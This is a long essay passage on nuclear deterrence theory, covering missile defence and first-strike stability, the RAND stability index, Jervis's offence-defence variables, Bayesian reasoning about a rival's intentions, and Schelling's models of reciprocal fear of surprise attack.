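A perfect defence removes the incentive to strike first that makes a partial defence dangerous. If it stops every missile and cannot run out of interceptors, none of the enemy's 800 missiles lands when the enemy fires first, and none of the 300 that survive a first strike lands when it fires second. The owner therefore gains no protection by going first. It can wait through a false alarm, since it would lose nothing even if the alarm were real. Only one part of the second premise holds for a perfect defence. The defence removes the enemy's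 power to retaliate with missiles, but it does so whoever strikes first.

The enemy still has reason to be afraid, because the owner could attack whenever it liked, even without a crisis, and suffer nothing in return. Once the defence was complete, the enemy's missiles would be as useless in a first strike as in retaliation, so if it meant to use them, it would have to do so before then. A perfect defence thus creates a temptation to make a preventive attack, whereas a partial one creates a temptation to make a pre-emptive attack.

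A preventive attack on the country building the defence would bring on the destruction that the attacker feared, years earlier and for certain, because that country would still have its own retaliatory force. To choose such an attack, a government would have to be nearly sure that its rival would attack once it was immune, and doubt that bombers, cruise missiles or other weapons could get round the defence. The government seems more likely to build those weapons.

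A country also could not install a perfect defence overnight. If it added interceptors year by year, it would pass through the middle rows of the table, where striking first helps most. Its rival would face the risk of a pre-emptive war during those years and the prospect of permanent helplessness after them.

### The RAND index

In the 1980s several analysts at RAND tried to measure how much each side would gain by striking first. The best known was Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general. He described the work in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008 with a foreword by Schelling. The usual test of deterrence compared what Soviet leaders would lose by starting a nuclear war with what they would lose by leaving things as they were, which was nothing. Kent thought leaders in a crisis would instead compare striking first with waiting and perhaps being struck.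 He traced this idea to *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling wrote of "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

Kent distinguished *first-strike stability* from the broader idea of crisis stability. A crisis might also get out of hand because of stress, false information or a misreading of the enemy's intentions, and he did not believe anyone could put numbers on those. First-strike stability depends only on what forces the two sides have and how ready they are. With his colleagues Randall DeValk and David Thaler, he defined the cost of a nuclear war to one side as:

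C = D(own) + 0.3 × (1 − D(other))

Here D is the share of a country's "value" that the war destroys, counting its population, war industries, leadership and some of its armed forces. The second term means that each side also regrets damage it fails to inflict, but less than a third as much as damage it suffers. To estimate D, the analysts drew a curve for each country that flattened as the number of weapons rose, because the first weapons would hit the most valuable targets. They estimated that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80 per cent of American value but only about 55 per cent of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.

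If C₁ is the cost of striking first and C₂ the cost of striking second, the index of first-strike stability is:

(C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)

Each ratio, like the last column of the table, is the chance of enemy attack above which a government minimising its expected cost would strike first. The index is 1 if neither side can reduce its cost by striking first, and 0 if either side could reduce its cost to zero by doing so.

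Suppose that whichever side strikes first suffers 60 per cent damage and inflicts 70 per cent. Its cost is 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.69, and the other side's is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.82. Each ratio is 0.84, and the index is about 0.71. If both sides then build partial defences, so that the side striking first suffers only 20 per cent damage but still inflicts 70 per cent, the costs become 0.29 and 0.94, and the index falls to about 0.10.

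In 1986, Dean Wilkening and Kenneth Watman carried out a parallel study at RAND, *Strategic Defenses and First-Strike Stability*. Chrzanowski, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, grouped it with Kent's among models that simulate an exchange twice, once with each side striking first. In these models, a large difference between the two outcomes counts as a sign of instability.

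### Results for defences of different sizes

Kent and DeValk measured a defence by how many warheads it could stop. They used the term *assured survival* if it could stop the enemy's whole missile force, and *conditional survival* if it could stop retaliation but not a first strike. A country with conditional survival is safe from missiles only if it attacks first.

Kent's memoir gives a hypothetical example. The United States has 5,000 missile warheads, with 2,000 on land and 3,000 on submarines at sea. The Soviet Union has 7,000, including 5,000 suited to attacking missile silos. Each side's defence can stop 3,800 warheads. If the Soviet Union strikes first with those 5,000, 1,200 get through and destroy all but 800 of the land-based American warheads. The United States then has 3,800 warheads left to fire, and the Soviet defence can stop them all. If the Soviet Union waits and the United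 States fires all 5,000 of its warheads, 1,200 land on Soviet territory.

The United States, by contrast, has only 1,500 warheads suited to attacking silos in this example, and the Soviet defence would stop them all. All 7,000 Soviet warheads would then be available for retaliation, and 3,200 of them would land. Equal defences thus give the Soviet Union a strong reason to strike first and the United States none. The example leaves out bombers, which could still retaliate, and Kent thought the United States would need to rely heavily on them if both sides were building defences.

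Kent and Thaler then calculated the index for many combinations of American and Soviet defences, using the offensive forces of about 1989. Stability was fairly high with no defences. It was also high when one side had a very strong defence and the other had none, and when both had very strong ones. Stability was lower between these cases, in what Kent called a "sinkhole", where the United States could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,000 to 5,000. The sinkhole tended to be deeper where the United States had the stronger defence, because the Soviet Union had few bombers on alert to make up for the missiles that would not get through.

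The chart shows the same pattern as the table, with the danger in the middle. Kent recalled showing it to a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. The official put his finger near the lowest point and said, "This is where we want to be."

Kent and Thaler concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (1990) that stability would generally fall if the two sides competed to deploy nationwide defences. They thought some level of defence might handle accidental launches and attacks by smaller powers without reducing stability, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level. Kent and DeValk had warned in *Strategic Defenses and the Transition to Assured Survival* (1986) that the danger would increase if an enemy could attack the defences themselves, or if both sides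 kept building weapons that could destroy silos while leaving their own missiles unprotected.

### What the index leaves out

The high score for a strong defence on one side only follows from the formula. If American cities are safe whoever strikes first, and the Soviet Union suffers 90 per cent damage either way, neither side gains by going first. The index is then exactly 1, a perfect score, even though the United States could destroy the Soviet Union at will. The index measures the danger of a crisis between two frightened governments, but not the fear of unprovoked attack that a perfect defence would cause.

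Its value also depends on debatable choices, such as the weight of 0.3 and the shape of the damage curves. Kent used it mainly to compare sets of forces and did not treat it as a measure of how stable the world was. Chrzanowski thought the detailed results of such studies mattered less than their almost self-evident lesson that weapons should be based where they would survive. Kent similarly recommended that leaders send submarines to sea and put bombers on alert early in a crisis, although most people regarded such steps as provocative.

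Davis (1989), writing at RAND, made a more basic criticism in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*. He argued that analysts usually give too much prominence to calculations about forces. He wrote short stories that led plausibly to a first strike, compared them with psychological research on errors of judgement, and classified the reasoning that could lead a leader to attack. Most of it involved desperation and fatalism. A leader might conclude that war was inevitable and imminent, or that striking first offered the only chance of survival, however small. Leaders under stress might also focus on the best or worst case instead of the expected one.

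This criticism concerns how likely an enemy attack seems to a leader, which Kent's reasoning required but his index omitted. The ratio of costs shows only how likely an attack must seem before striking first looks worthwhile. The likelihood a leader perceives depends on his or her state of mind, and in a bad enough crisis it might exceed any threshold in the table, with or without a defence. The threshold still matters in milder crises. Davis himself wanted leaders to hear constantly that even a first strike could not save their country, so that they would see no gain in hurrying. A partial defence would make that message less convincing.

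The index also assumes that there are only two nuclear powers. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (1995) extended the analysis to all the major nuclear countries and every possible coalition among them. Small and medium-sized defences usually reduced stability when there were only two powers, as Kent had found, but American and Russian defences of that size increased it when there were many. The defences gave the United States and Russia more incentive to strike first and the other countries less, and the second effect was larger. Whether that would make the world safer depends on how a war between the United States and Russia, which have by far the most weapons, compares with a war involving other countries.

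## Whether an adversary can tell protection from preparation to attack

The case against missile defence assumes that an adversary cannot tell from the defence whether its owner means to attack. Schelling's best example comes from 1914. In the extracts from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprinted, he describes how the armies of continental Europe relied on reservists and on railways to carry them to the border with their horses and supplies. The steps by which a country prepared for war were "the same as the steps by which it would launch war". A neighbour watching the trains could not tell whether the army was going to the border to meet an invasion or to begin one.

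Mobilisation was also hard to stop. Schelling compared it to rush hour at Grand Central, where any pause disrupts everything behind it. For Russia, full mobilisation would have been a prudent precaution against Germany, but it would also have threatened Germany and might have provoked a German mobilisation. Partial mobilisation, against Austria alone, would not have threatened Germany. But Russia could not have expanded it into a full mobilisation, so it would have left Russia exposed to a German attack.

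Schelling thought that 1914 would have gone very differently if the European powers had been islands a hundred miles apart. Each could then have relied on shore batteries, and on submarines to sink troopships, and these weapons are of little use for an invasion. The ambiguity therefore came from land borders and railways, not from preparing for war as such.

He saw the same problem in 1960s Israel. Its army consisted mostly of reservists, who could not stay mobilised for long because they made up most of the country's able-bodied workers. Once Israel called them up, it would have to choose between striking before enemy forces assembled and waiting to see whether both sides would stand down. In 1967, a year after the book appeared, Israel mobilised in May and struck first in June.

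Mobilisation gives an adversary some information. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that a state has to pay for it whether or not war follows, so a government that is only bluffing has a reason not to do it. But mobilising also improves the state's chances if it fights, so it makes attacking more attractive even as it shows that the government is serious about defending itself.

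### Filling the shelters

Civil defence poses a similar problem. The best time to fill shelters is before the war starts. A government that waited until missiles were in the air would depend on procedures nobody had tried under realistic conditions. If it started earlier, families could assemble, turn off the gas and electricity, and bring the old and the sick.

If a government sheltered its people before it was certain of war, an enemy that saw this would learn that the government expected a war and might conclude that it intended to start one. A government that was planning a surprise attack would face what Schelling called a hard choice between warning the enemy by sheltering its people and leaving them unprepared for retaliation.

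People also could not stay in the shelters indefinitely. After two or three weeks without a war, their leaders would come under pressure to act before the population's endurance ran out. Sending everyone home would be a dramatic signal too, but an ambiguous one, because it might mean either that the crisis was easing or that the country could no longer keep itself ready. Schelling noted the same difficulty with a more exotic defence, a thick layer of smoke to block the heat of nuclear explosions, which would work best if someone lit the smudge pots before the war began.

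Interceptors need no such preparations. Strategists call them "active" defences and shelters "passive", but Schelling thought the reverse was true in the ordinary sense of the words. Interceptors around a city would "sit still in constant readiness" and fire only when hostile objects appeared overhead. He allowed for exceptions, such as a defence using short-lived satellites that a country would have to launch when it expected an attack.

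An interceptor site therefore adds no new warning sign in a crisis, although it still affects how much each side would gain by striking first. It causes alarm mostly during the years of construction. An adversary that sees a city's population moving into shelters may have only hours to judge what the government intends this week. If it sees a radar being built, it has years to judge what the country might do later, perhaps under leaders who have not yet taken office. In that time it can ask questions, negotiate or build weapons of its own.

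The lack of a signal from interceptors is not entirely reassuring. Empty shelters are mild evidence that no attack is coming, since a government about to attack would want its people under cover. Interceptors provide no such evidence, because they look the same on the eve of a surprise attack as on any other day. They also spare an attacker the hard choice Schelling described between protecting its cities and keeping the attack secret.

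### Jervis's two variables

Within a country, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked when states can do the same and concluded that it depends mainly on two things.

One factor Jervis considered is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. In his account, an arms race is likely if a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. A crisis is dangerous if a state does better with its existing forces by attacking than by waiting.

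The other variable is whether the weapons and policies that protect a state differ from those that let it attack. Jervis thought this could matter even more, because an advantage for the defence only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between the two kinds of weapon "comes close to abolishing it". Peaceful states could then buy only defensive weapons and recognise one another by their purchases. They would also get some warning if a neighbour began to buy offensive ones.

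Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds. The table includes the nuclear forces that Jervis thought would produce each one.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. Both sides rely on vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles. | The security dilemma exists, but peaceful states may manage it. Both sides rely on well-protected land missiles with one warhead each. |
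| **States can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Both sides rely on submarines, and each can find the other's. | Doubly stable. Both sides rely on submarines that nobody can find, and nobody takes limited nuclear war seriously. |

Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, although he admitted his theory could not easily explain how the powers had avoided war in several earlier crises. He also thought their leaders had misjudged their own weapons. Trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. If governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory, and Europe would have been in the doubly stable world.

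The railway timetables in Schelling's example were so dangerous partly because generals wrongly believed that speed would decide the war. Misunderstanding can also help to keep the peace. Jervis remarked that the 1950s would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable their bombers were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

### A weapon that everyone can identify

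Jervis accepted that no country could defend its population against a large nuclear attack, but he thought secure retaliatory forces had much the same effect as a strong defence. They were cheap, since the United States spent less than one per cent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and both sides could have them at the same time.

Jervis, like Schelling, reversed the usual labels: "In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense." He considered the hardening of missile sites purely defensive because it does not make a first strike easier. He classed highly accurate warheads and city defences, whether interceptors or shelters, as predominantly offensive. He also cited the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences as one of the rare agreements that restrict weapons useful for attack.

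On this account, a defence of cities is fairly easy to interpret. A rival can see whether interceptors stand around a capital or around a field of missile silos, and can work out how they would affect retaliation. Jervis thought land-based missiles were much harder to interpret, because a state could use them either to retaliate against cities or to attack the other side's missiles first.

An adversary can know what a weapon does without knowing why its owner bought it, so this need not contradict the claim that an adversary cannot infer a state's motives from its missile defence. Weapons reveal motives only if peaceful states go without offensive ones, which is easier with some weapons than with others. Most of the governments at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly valuable for attack. A peaceful country could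 go without those if its neighbours did too, but going without a defence of its cities leaves its own people exposed.

Jervis saw this problem with weapons that hunt missile submarines, which also threaten an enemy's ability to retaliate. He thought states strongly desire more protection than an enemy's fear of retaliation gives them. A government that knows it would not expand even if its cities were safe will probably assume that its rival knows this too. Peaceful and aggressive states may therefore want the same defences, so an adversary that identifies them correctly may still learn very little about their owner's intentions.

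### The dispute over sorting weapons

Even before nuclear weapons existed, people doubted that weapons could be sorted into offensive and defensive. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the interwar disarmament talks, said a weapon was one or the other depending on "which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister similarly thought one could only ask what the country concerned intended. His British counterpart, Sir John Simon, replied that even without a fine line, practical people could see that some things lay well to one side or the other.

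Jervis mostly agreed with Simon, but several of his examples support Madariaga. Hitler built a line of forts, as the French did. In 1936 the German foreign minister explained that once it was finished and France could no longer enter German territory, the countries of Central Europe would begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies. Jervis also judged that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem clearly defensive because they have to wait for the enemy's aircraft to arrive. This is probably the closest conventional parallel to the fear about missile defence, because the Egyptian missiles helped an attack by weakening the response to it.

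Schelling thought that most weapons lay between his two pure types. He added in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* that sorting weapons takes technical analysis, and that the two sides may reach different answers. For a weapon still in development, the analysis has to rely on forecasts. This is a particular problem for missile defence, because the owner may worry that its interceptors will fail while the adversary has to consider that they might work.

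Some critics reject the whole approach. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* notes that supporters have used the theory to explain many things, from the causes of war to how much states care about relative gains, while critics doubt that it is useful. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it nearly always makes them compete for the means to security. If so, they cannot really reach the safer worlds in Jervis's table, whatever weapons they choose.

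The 1972 treaty is hard to reconcile with such a general claim, because two great powers agreed to leave their cities largely undefended. But both kept improving their offensive missiles afterwards, as one would expect from Rosato's argument.

### How much a purchase reveals

Evidence about a rival's intentions comes in degrees, although the claim that an adversary "cannot tell" makes it sound all or nothing. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive, meaning that the rival would attack if it could do so safely. The rival then builds a nationwide missile defence. How much the government should raise its estimate depends on how much more likely an aggressive state is than a peaceful one to build such a defence.

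If 20 of 100 rivals are aggressive, and aggressive states build a defence with probability 0.9 and peaceful ones with probability 0.6, we would expect 18 aggressive states and 48 peaceful ones to build. Since 18 of the 66 builders are aggressive, seeing a rival build raises the estimated probability that it is aggressive only from 20 to 27 per cent. If both kinds of state were equally likely to build, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent.

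The same calculation works with odds. The government multiplies the odds that its rival is aggressive by the ratio of the two probabilities:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability if aggressive ÷ probability if peaceful)

Here the prior odds are 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio is 1.5, which gives odds of 3 to 8, or a probability of about 27 per cent.

Now suppose that some of the builders also buy accurate counterforce missiles. Aggressive states buy both the defence and the missiles with probability 0.8, and peaceful states with probability 0.2, so 16 of the 20 aggressive states and 16 of the 80 peaceful ones have both. A government whose rival has bought both should raise its estimate of the chance that the rival is aggressive from 20 to 50 per cent.

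The remaining 34 states built a defence but did not buy the missiles. Two are aggressive and 32 are peaceful, so the estimated chance that such a rival is aggressive falls to about 6 per cent. The interceptors are the same whether or not the owner buys the missiles, so an adversary may learn much more from the owner's other purchases than from the defence.

These probabilities are invented, and a real government would have to argue about each of them. The figure for peaceful states is especially uncertain, because a peaceful country that had promised to defend its allies, as the United States had promised Western Europe, might well buy both. If peaceful states bought the package with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2, the purchase would raise the estimate only to 29 per cent. An adversary would therefore find it harder to judge the intentions of a superpower with allies than those of a country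 that defends only itself.

The number of weapons a state buys is also evidence of its intentions. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. According to Jervis, Chamberlain answered that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. He was right to be suspicious, but Jervis warned that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how much they menace others, and so may think a neighbour has more weapons than it needs for defence.

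### Counting the same evidence several times

Governments seem to judge missile defences together with a rival's other actions. Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that people in China saw several parts of the Obama administration's "pivot" to Asia as signs of hostility: stronger American missile defences in East Asia, the deployment of US Marines to Australia, the assertion of American interests in the South China Sea, and closer ties with Vietnam, India, Myanmar and old allies.

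An adversary that treats each consequence of a single policy as separate evidence of hostility will become far too sure of its conclusion. Suppose that each of these six moves is 1.5 times as likely to come from a hostile state as from a peaceful one. If the moves were independent, together they would raise the estimated probability of hostility from 20 per cent to 74 per cent. But if all six followed from one decision to pay more attention to Asia, they would count as one piece of evidence and raise it only to 27 per cent.

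A defence may also frighten an adversary without changing its estimate of the rival's intentions. When peaceful and aggressive states are equally likely to build a defence, the chance that the rival is aggressive stays at 20 per cent, but an aggressive rival can now do more harm. The adversary fears that harm, even though the defence looks no more like preparation for an attack than like protection.

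The owner's intentions might also change. Jervis noted that governments cannot bind their successors, and a missile defence may outlast several of them. So even an adversary that knew exactly why a government built the defence could not be sure how a later government would use it.

### The price of looking peaceful

The political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. According to his *Fear Factor* (2024), the standard advice is to deter a greedy state by strengthening one's military advantages and showing resolve. The choice is harder with an insecure state, because these measures may add to the fear that is making it arm.

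Defensive realists such as Glaser think a state can reveal something about its motives through its choice of forces. In the example above, a government that wanted a missile defence could look peaceful by not buying accurate counterforce missiles. Schelling similarly suggested that if the United States kept some bombers in the air so they would survive an attack, it might have to choose flight patterns that plainly made them safer and not quicker to attack.

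*Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* argues that a state which only wants security must often make itself more vulnerable to possible aggressors in order to prove it. Giving up counterforce missiles is convincing because a state that planned to attack would want to keep them. But a peaceful state might want them too, in case war came. Giving them up is informative only because it makes the state more vulnerable, and a cautious government may decide that the risk is too great.

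Trust also affects how well such gestures work. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2021) tested political scientist Andrew Kydd's formal model of reassurance in laboratory experiments. Signals changed players' behaviour in the direction the model predicted, but players cooperated much less often than it predicted, and reassurance depended heavily on how much they trusted each other beforehand.

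Prior trust matters even to a perfectly rational observer. If the observer initially puts the chance that a rival is an aggressor at 20 per cent, seeing the rival build a defence without counterforce missiles lowers the estimate to 6 per cent. If the estimate starts at 80 per cent, the same restraint lowers it only to 50 per cent, even though the rival has forgone the same missiles.

### Seeing one's own side from outside

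The owner of a missile defence also has to interpret the adversary's reaction to it. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, whether a nation not planning aggression had any reason to fear the NATO treaty. Acheson said it had none, and that anyone who complained should remember the biblical warning that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Jervis used this exchange to show how the security dilemma gets worse. A government that believes its peaceful aims are obvious will take any objection to its weapons as proof that the objector is aggressive. If it applied this reasoning to missile defence, it would conclude that only a country planning to attack could object.

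A natural remedy would be for each side to imagine how it looks to the other. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes a growing body of opinion that doing so would promote peace and cooperation, and notes that the idea has influenced the foreign policy of two Democratic US administrations.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) tested the remedy in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*. They ran a survey experiment with members of the public in the United States and China to compare how people on each side of the rivalry thought about the other. They also examined how taking the rival's perspective affected people's policy preferences.

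They found evidence of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it could often lead them towards escalation instead of cooperation. The effect depended on what they already believed. This makes sense if people who already see the rival as hostile also imagine hostility when they take its point of view. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, similarly warns that perspective taking has its own biases and can make a conflict worse.

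Bell and Quek came closer to testing Jervis's theory in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (2025). They ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to consider four things that scholars expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side may be frightening the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the threat respondents perceived.

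This suggests that explaining that a weapon is defensive may not calm a rival's public. It is weaker evidence against Jervis, who was writing about actual differences between military forces. A survey prompt provides much less information than ten years in which a rival builds hidden submarines and nothing that threatens one's own submarines.

The people in these surveys were also not the officials who would assess a missile defence, who would have intelligence reports and months to study them. That difference may matter less than it seems. In a 2022 analysis of 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with the general public, Kertzer found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions.

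Officials also tend to make their judgements in groups. In an experiment published in 2025, Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. Resolve differs from aggressiveness, but if groups judge both the same way, a committee that first sees a missile defence as a threat may change its view little when the owner later shows restraint.

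## How fear of attack can lead to attack

Whatever a government concludes about a rival's intentions, it has to decide what to do while some risk of attack remains. Suppose that peace costs it nothing, that striking first costs it *a*, because the enemy retaliates, and that suffering a first strike costs it *b*. As in the earlier calculation with warheads, striking is cheaper once the chance of an enemy attack, *p*, exceeds the ratio of the two costs:

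p > a/b

If *a* is 60 and *b* is 100, the threshold is 0.60. A missile defence can reduce the losses from going first by a larger proportion than the losses from going second, because it works better against retaliation that a first strike has already weakened. If it cuts *a* to 20 and *b* to 80, the threshold falls to 0.25. A government that put the chance of an enemy attack at 30 per cent would then strike, though it would have waited if it had no defence.

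The formula does not explain where *p* comes from. The enemy is making the same calculation, so it may attack partly because it fears an attack itself. This suggests that two frightened governments could start a war that neither wants, even if their suspicions were small at first. Schelling examined this idea in 1958 and found it mostly wrong for governments that calculate, though it can be right for those that depend on nervous people or sensitive warning systems.

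### The householder and the burglar

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, imagined a householder going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. The burglar may prefer to leave quietly, and the householder may be happy to let him. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects *him* to shoot, and so on, and each layer of suspicion seems to add a reason to fire.

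One could write this as a chain of probabilities, starting with the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, then the chance that he thinks the householder really wants to, then the chance that he thinks the householder thinks he does. If any link were enough to make him shoot, a 10 per cent chance at each link would give a 41 per cent chance of a shot after five links and 65 per cent after ten. Schelling rejected this approach because no rule generates the probabilities. Each is a separate guess, so the total depends on how many guesses a player has the time and stamina to make.

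He turned instead to a game in which both sides know the payoffs. Each cell in the table lists West's payoff first and East's second.

| | East attacks | East holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **West attacks** | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| **West holds back** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Peace is best for both, so two rational players who understood each other would hold back. Schelling therefore assumed that each side might attack anyway, by accident, through irrationality or because it secretly prefers war, and that both sides know how likely each is to do so.

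If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, West can expect 0.4 from attacking and 0.64 if both hold back. Both therefore hold back, and the danger is unchanged. If the chance is 80 per cent for each, West can expect 0.1 from attacking and only 0.04 if both hold back. East is in the same position, so both attack and both get nothing. The change comes at 50 per cent in this example. More generally, a player holds back as long as the other's chance of attacking irrationally is below 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack.

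Fear of the other side's fear either adds nothing to the danger the players started with or makes war certain. It never raises the chance of attack from, say, 20 per cent to 30 per cent. If East's chance of attacking irrationally is even slightly above the limit, West attacks, and East, knowing this, attacks too, however unlikely West was to attack irrationally. In the burglar case, if neither man would shoot merely because the other might be a killer, both can work this out, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original danger.

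Letting the players take turns does not change this, but it shows why a long crisis is more dangerous than a short one. If East has a 5 per cent chance of attacking irrationally at each turn, the chance that it will do so at some point passes 50 per cent when it has 14 turns to come, and West would then attack at the start.

A player can also benefit from being unable to surprise its opponent. Suppose East has a 60 per cent chance of attacking irrationally. West attacks at once and both get nothing. If West could not achieve surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking. The chance of an irrational attack above which West strikes first would rise from one-half to two-thirds, so West would hold back and both would do better. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

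A defence that stops retaliation makes its owner more likely to attack, because it makes a first strike more valuable. If it raises the value to West of a successful surprise attack from 0.5 to 0.8, and nothing else changes, West will attack once the chance of East attacking irrationally exceeds about 29 per cent.

All this assumes that both sides know the basic chances and know that the other knows them. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates doubt about what an adversary wants from doubt about what the adversary has seen and believes. For example, Sparta might have seen an Athenian naval build-up as aggressive, while Athens thought it merely confirmed the status quo and assumed Sparta agreed. Schelling's game allows for an attack that makes no sense, but not for this kind of misunderstanding.

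### When fear does multiply

The two men in the house are in more danger if they shoot from nervousness rather than calculation. The householder sees that the burglar is nervous and becomes more nervous himself, which frightens the burglar further. Each man's likelihood of shooting rises with the other's, even though neither decides to shoot. A committee can behave the same way even if its members are not nervous. If they need different amounts of evidence before they will vote for war, and chance absences affect the result, the committee becomes steadily more likely to vote to attack as its fear of being attacked grows.

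Schelling thought warning systems made this a practical problem even for rational governments. A warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given amount of money, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will retaliate on weaker evidence, and so becomes more likely to start a war because of a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and makes the same adjustment.

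How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each raises its own chance of a mistaken attack by half a percentage point for every point by which the other's chance rises. If some new worry adds one point to the first country's chance, the second country adds half a point, the first adds another quarter, and so on. The first country ends up 1.33 points higher and the second 0.67. If each adds 0.9 points instead of 0.5, they end up 5.3 and 4.7 points higher. In general, the first country's total is the original rise multiplied by

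1 / (1 − product of the two reactions)

If the product is 1 or more, the adjustments never settle, and the chance of war keeps rising until something outside the model stops it. Schelling called the system stable when the product is below 1.

A stable system can still be very dangerous. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, worked through an example with numbers chosen only for illustration. In it, the probabilities stop rising at a stable point where each side has about a 68 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, which makes war very likely.

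Officials worried about this while Schelling was writing. In late 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was placing up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. In April 1958, as Wilson recounts, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained of reports that American bombers had taken off because meteorites and birds had appeared on radar screens. He imagined two alerted air fleets sighting each other over the Arctic and each concluding that the other had started the war.

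Schelling gave a simpler example of two armed watchmen who patrol the same dark building. Each might mistake the other for a burglar and shoot. Both would be safer if they agreed to be a little slower to fire, but each would lose some protection against real burglars. They also cannot easily check that the agreement is being kept, because it concerns how much evidence each man will require before he shoots in the future. Two governments have the same difficulty, and one may discover a breach by being attacked. Schelling suggested that a rich country might do better to pay for its rival's warning system, though he pointed out that some improvements to warning systems would lead both sides to make them more sensitive and leave both worse off.

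Missile defence could make fear of attack more or less likely to lead to attack, because it pushes the two sides' reactions in opposite directions. Its owner can wait for better evidence, because ignoring a real attack would do it less harm. Its rival has reason to react faster, because any missiles it fails to launch in time may never get through. A rival that keeps its missiles on hidden submarines would have less need to hurry, though it might still worry about how many would get past the interceptors.

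### A borrowed idea of stability

Wilson argues that Schelling, though known as a game theorist, took the idea of stable deterrence from his training as a Keynesian economist in the 1940s, not from game theory. He had built models in which national income and total spending adjust to each other, and a multiplier makes income rise by more than the investment added. When his game, which had no multiplier, failed to produce gradual escalation, he applied the same methods to the chances of mistaken attack in a warning system, which does have one. He also reused his test for the stability of national income, which depends on which of two curves crosses the other from below.

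Schelling never acknowledged the connection, and told Wilson he could not see one. The evidence for it is the close match in the mathematics and the wording. It fits the view of Barry O'Neill, a game theorist who has written on war and calls the idea that game theory shaped nuclear strategy a "myth".

Wilson also found no sign in the 1958 paper that Schelling knew of the idea of a protected retaliatory force. Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND had recommended such forces for years without calling them stabilising. In September 1958, after Schelling's paper had circulated, Wohlstetter began a sentence in a draft with "The balance is unstable", crossed out "unstable", and went on to write about the effort needed "to devise a stable equilibrium". By December Schelling was defining stability as the ability of both sides to strike back.

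In the original model, stability depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Protecting weapons may affect those reactions, but it does not guarantee stability. The model also assumes that each government treats the other's current chance of attack as fixed, although it keeps changing in response. William Fellner, who had taught Schelling economics, had criticised an old model of competition between two firms for the same assumption. Schelling's partial answer was that the same settings are also an equilibrium if each government chooses only once and has to guess the other's choice. In that case, neither government needs to make the mistaken assumption.

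### Uncertainty about what the other side will do

Fifty years later, *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) described a situation in which fears do compound between rational players. In its model, each country has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of how much peace is worth. A country with a very low estimate attacks whatever it expects the other to do. A country with a slightly higher estimate would prefer peace, but it knows that the other's estimate may be lower than its own, so it attacks for fear of being attacked. This gives a country with a still higher estimate reason to fear attack, and so on.

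The process stops at an estimate where a country thinks the other has a 50 per cent chance of attacking. Two countries in equal positions therefore stay at peace only if each would hold back at those odds. This is true however small the errors in their estimates are.

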